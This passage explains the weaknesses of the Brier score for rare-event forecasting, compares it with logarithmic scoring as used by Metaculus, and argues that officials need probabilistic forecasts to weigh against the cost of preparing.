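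The Brier score has this weakness because it treats all errors of the same size alike, even though an unexpected crisis costs 60 times as much as an unnecessary precaution. A logarithmic score, such as the one Metaculus uses, punishes false certainty more, with an infinite penalty for a 0% forecast of an event that happens. The Brier penalty for that forecast is 1, only slightly more than the 0.98 for a forecast of 1%.

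Always forecasting "never" also does worse when the events are less rare, because its Brier score equals the share of events that happen. On the 33 Bright Line Watch questions whose events had not yet occurred when they opened, it would score 0.21 if none of the remaining events happens by the end of the year. That is not much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

Officials therefore need forecasts that give a probability, which they can weigh against the cost of preparing. In the example, "a crisis is unlikely" would be true at both 1% and 20%, but a government should prepare only at 20%.
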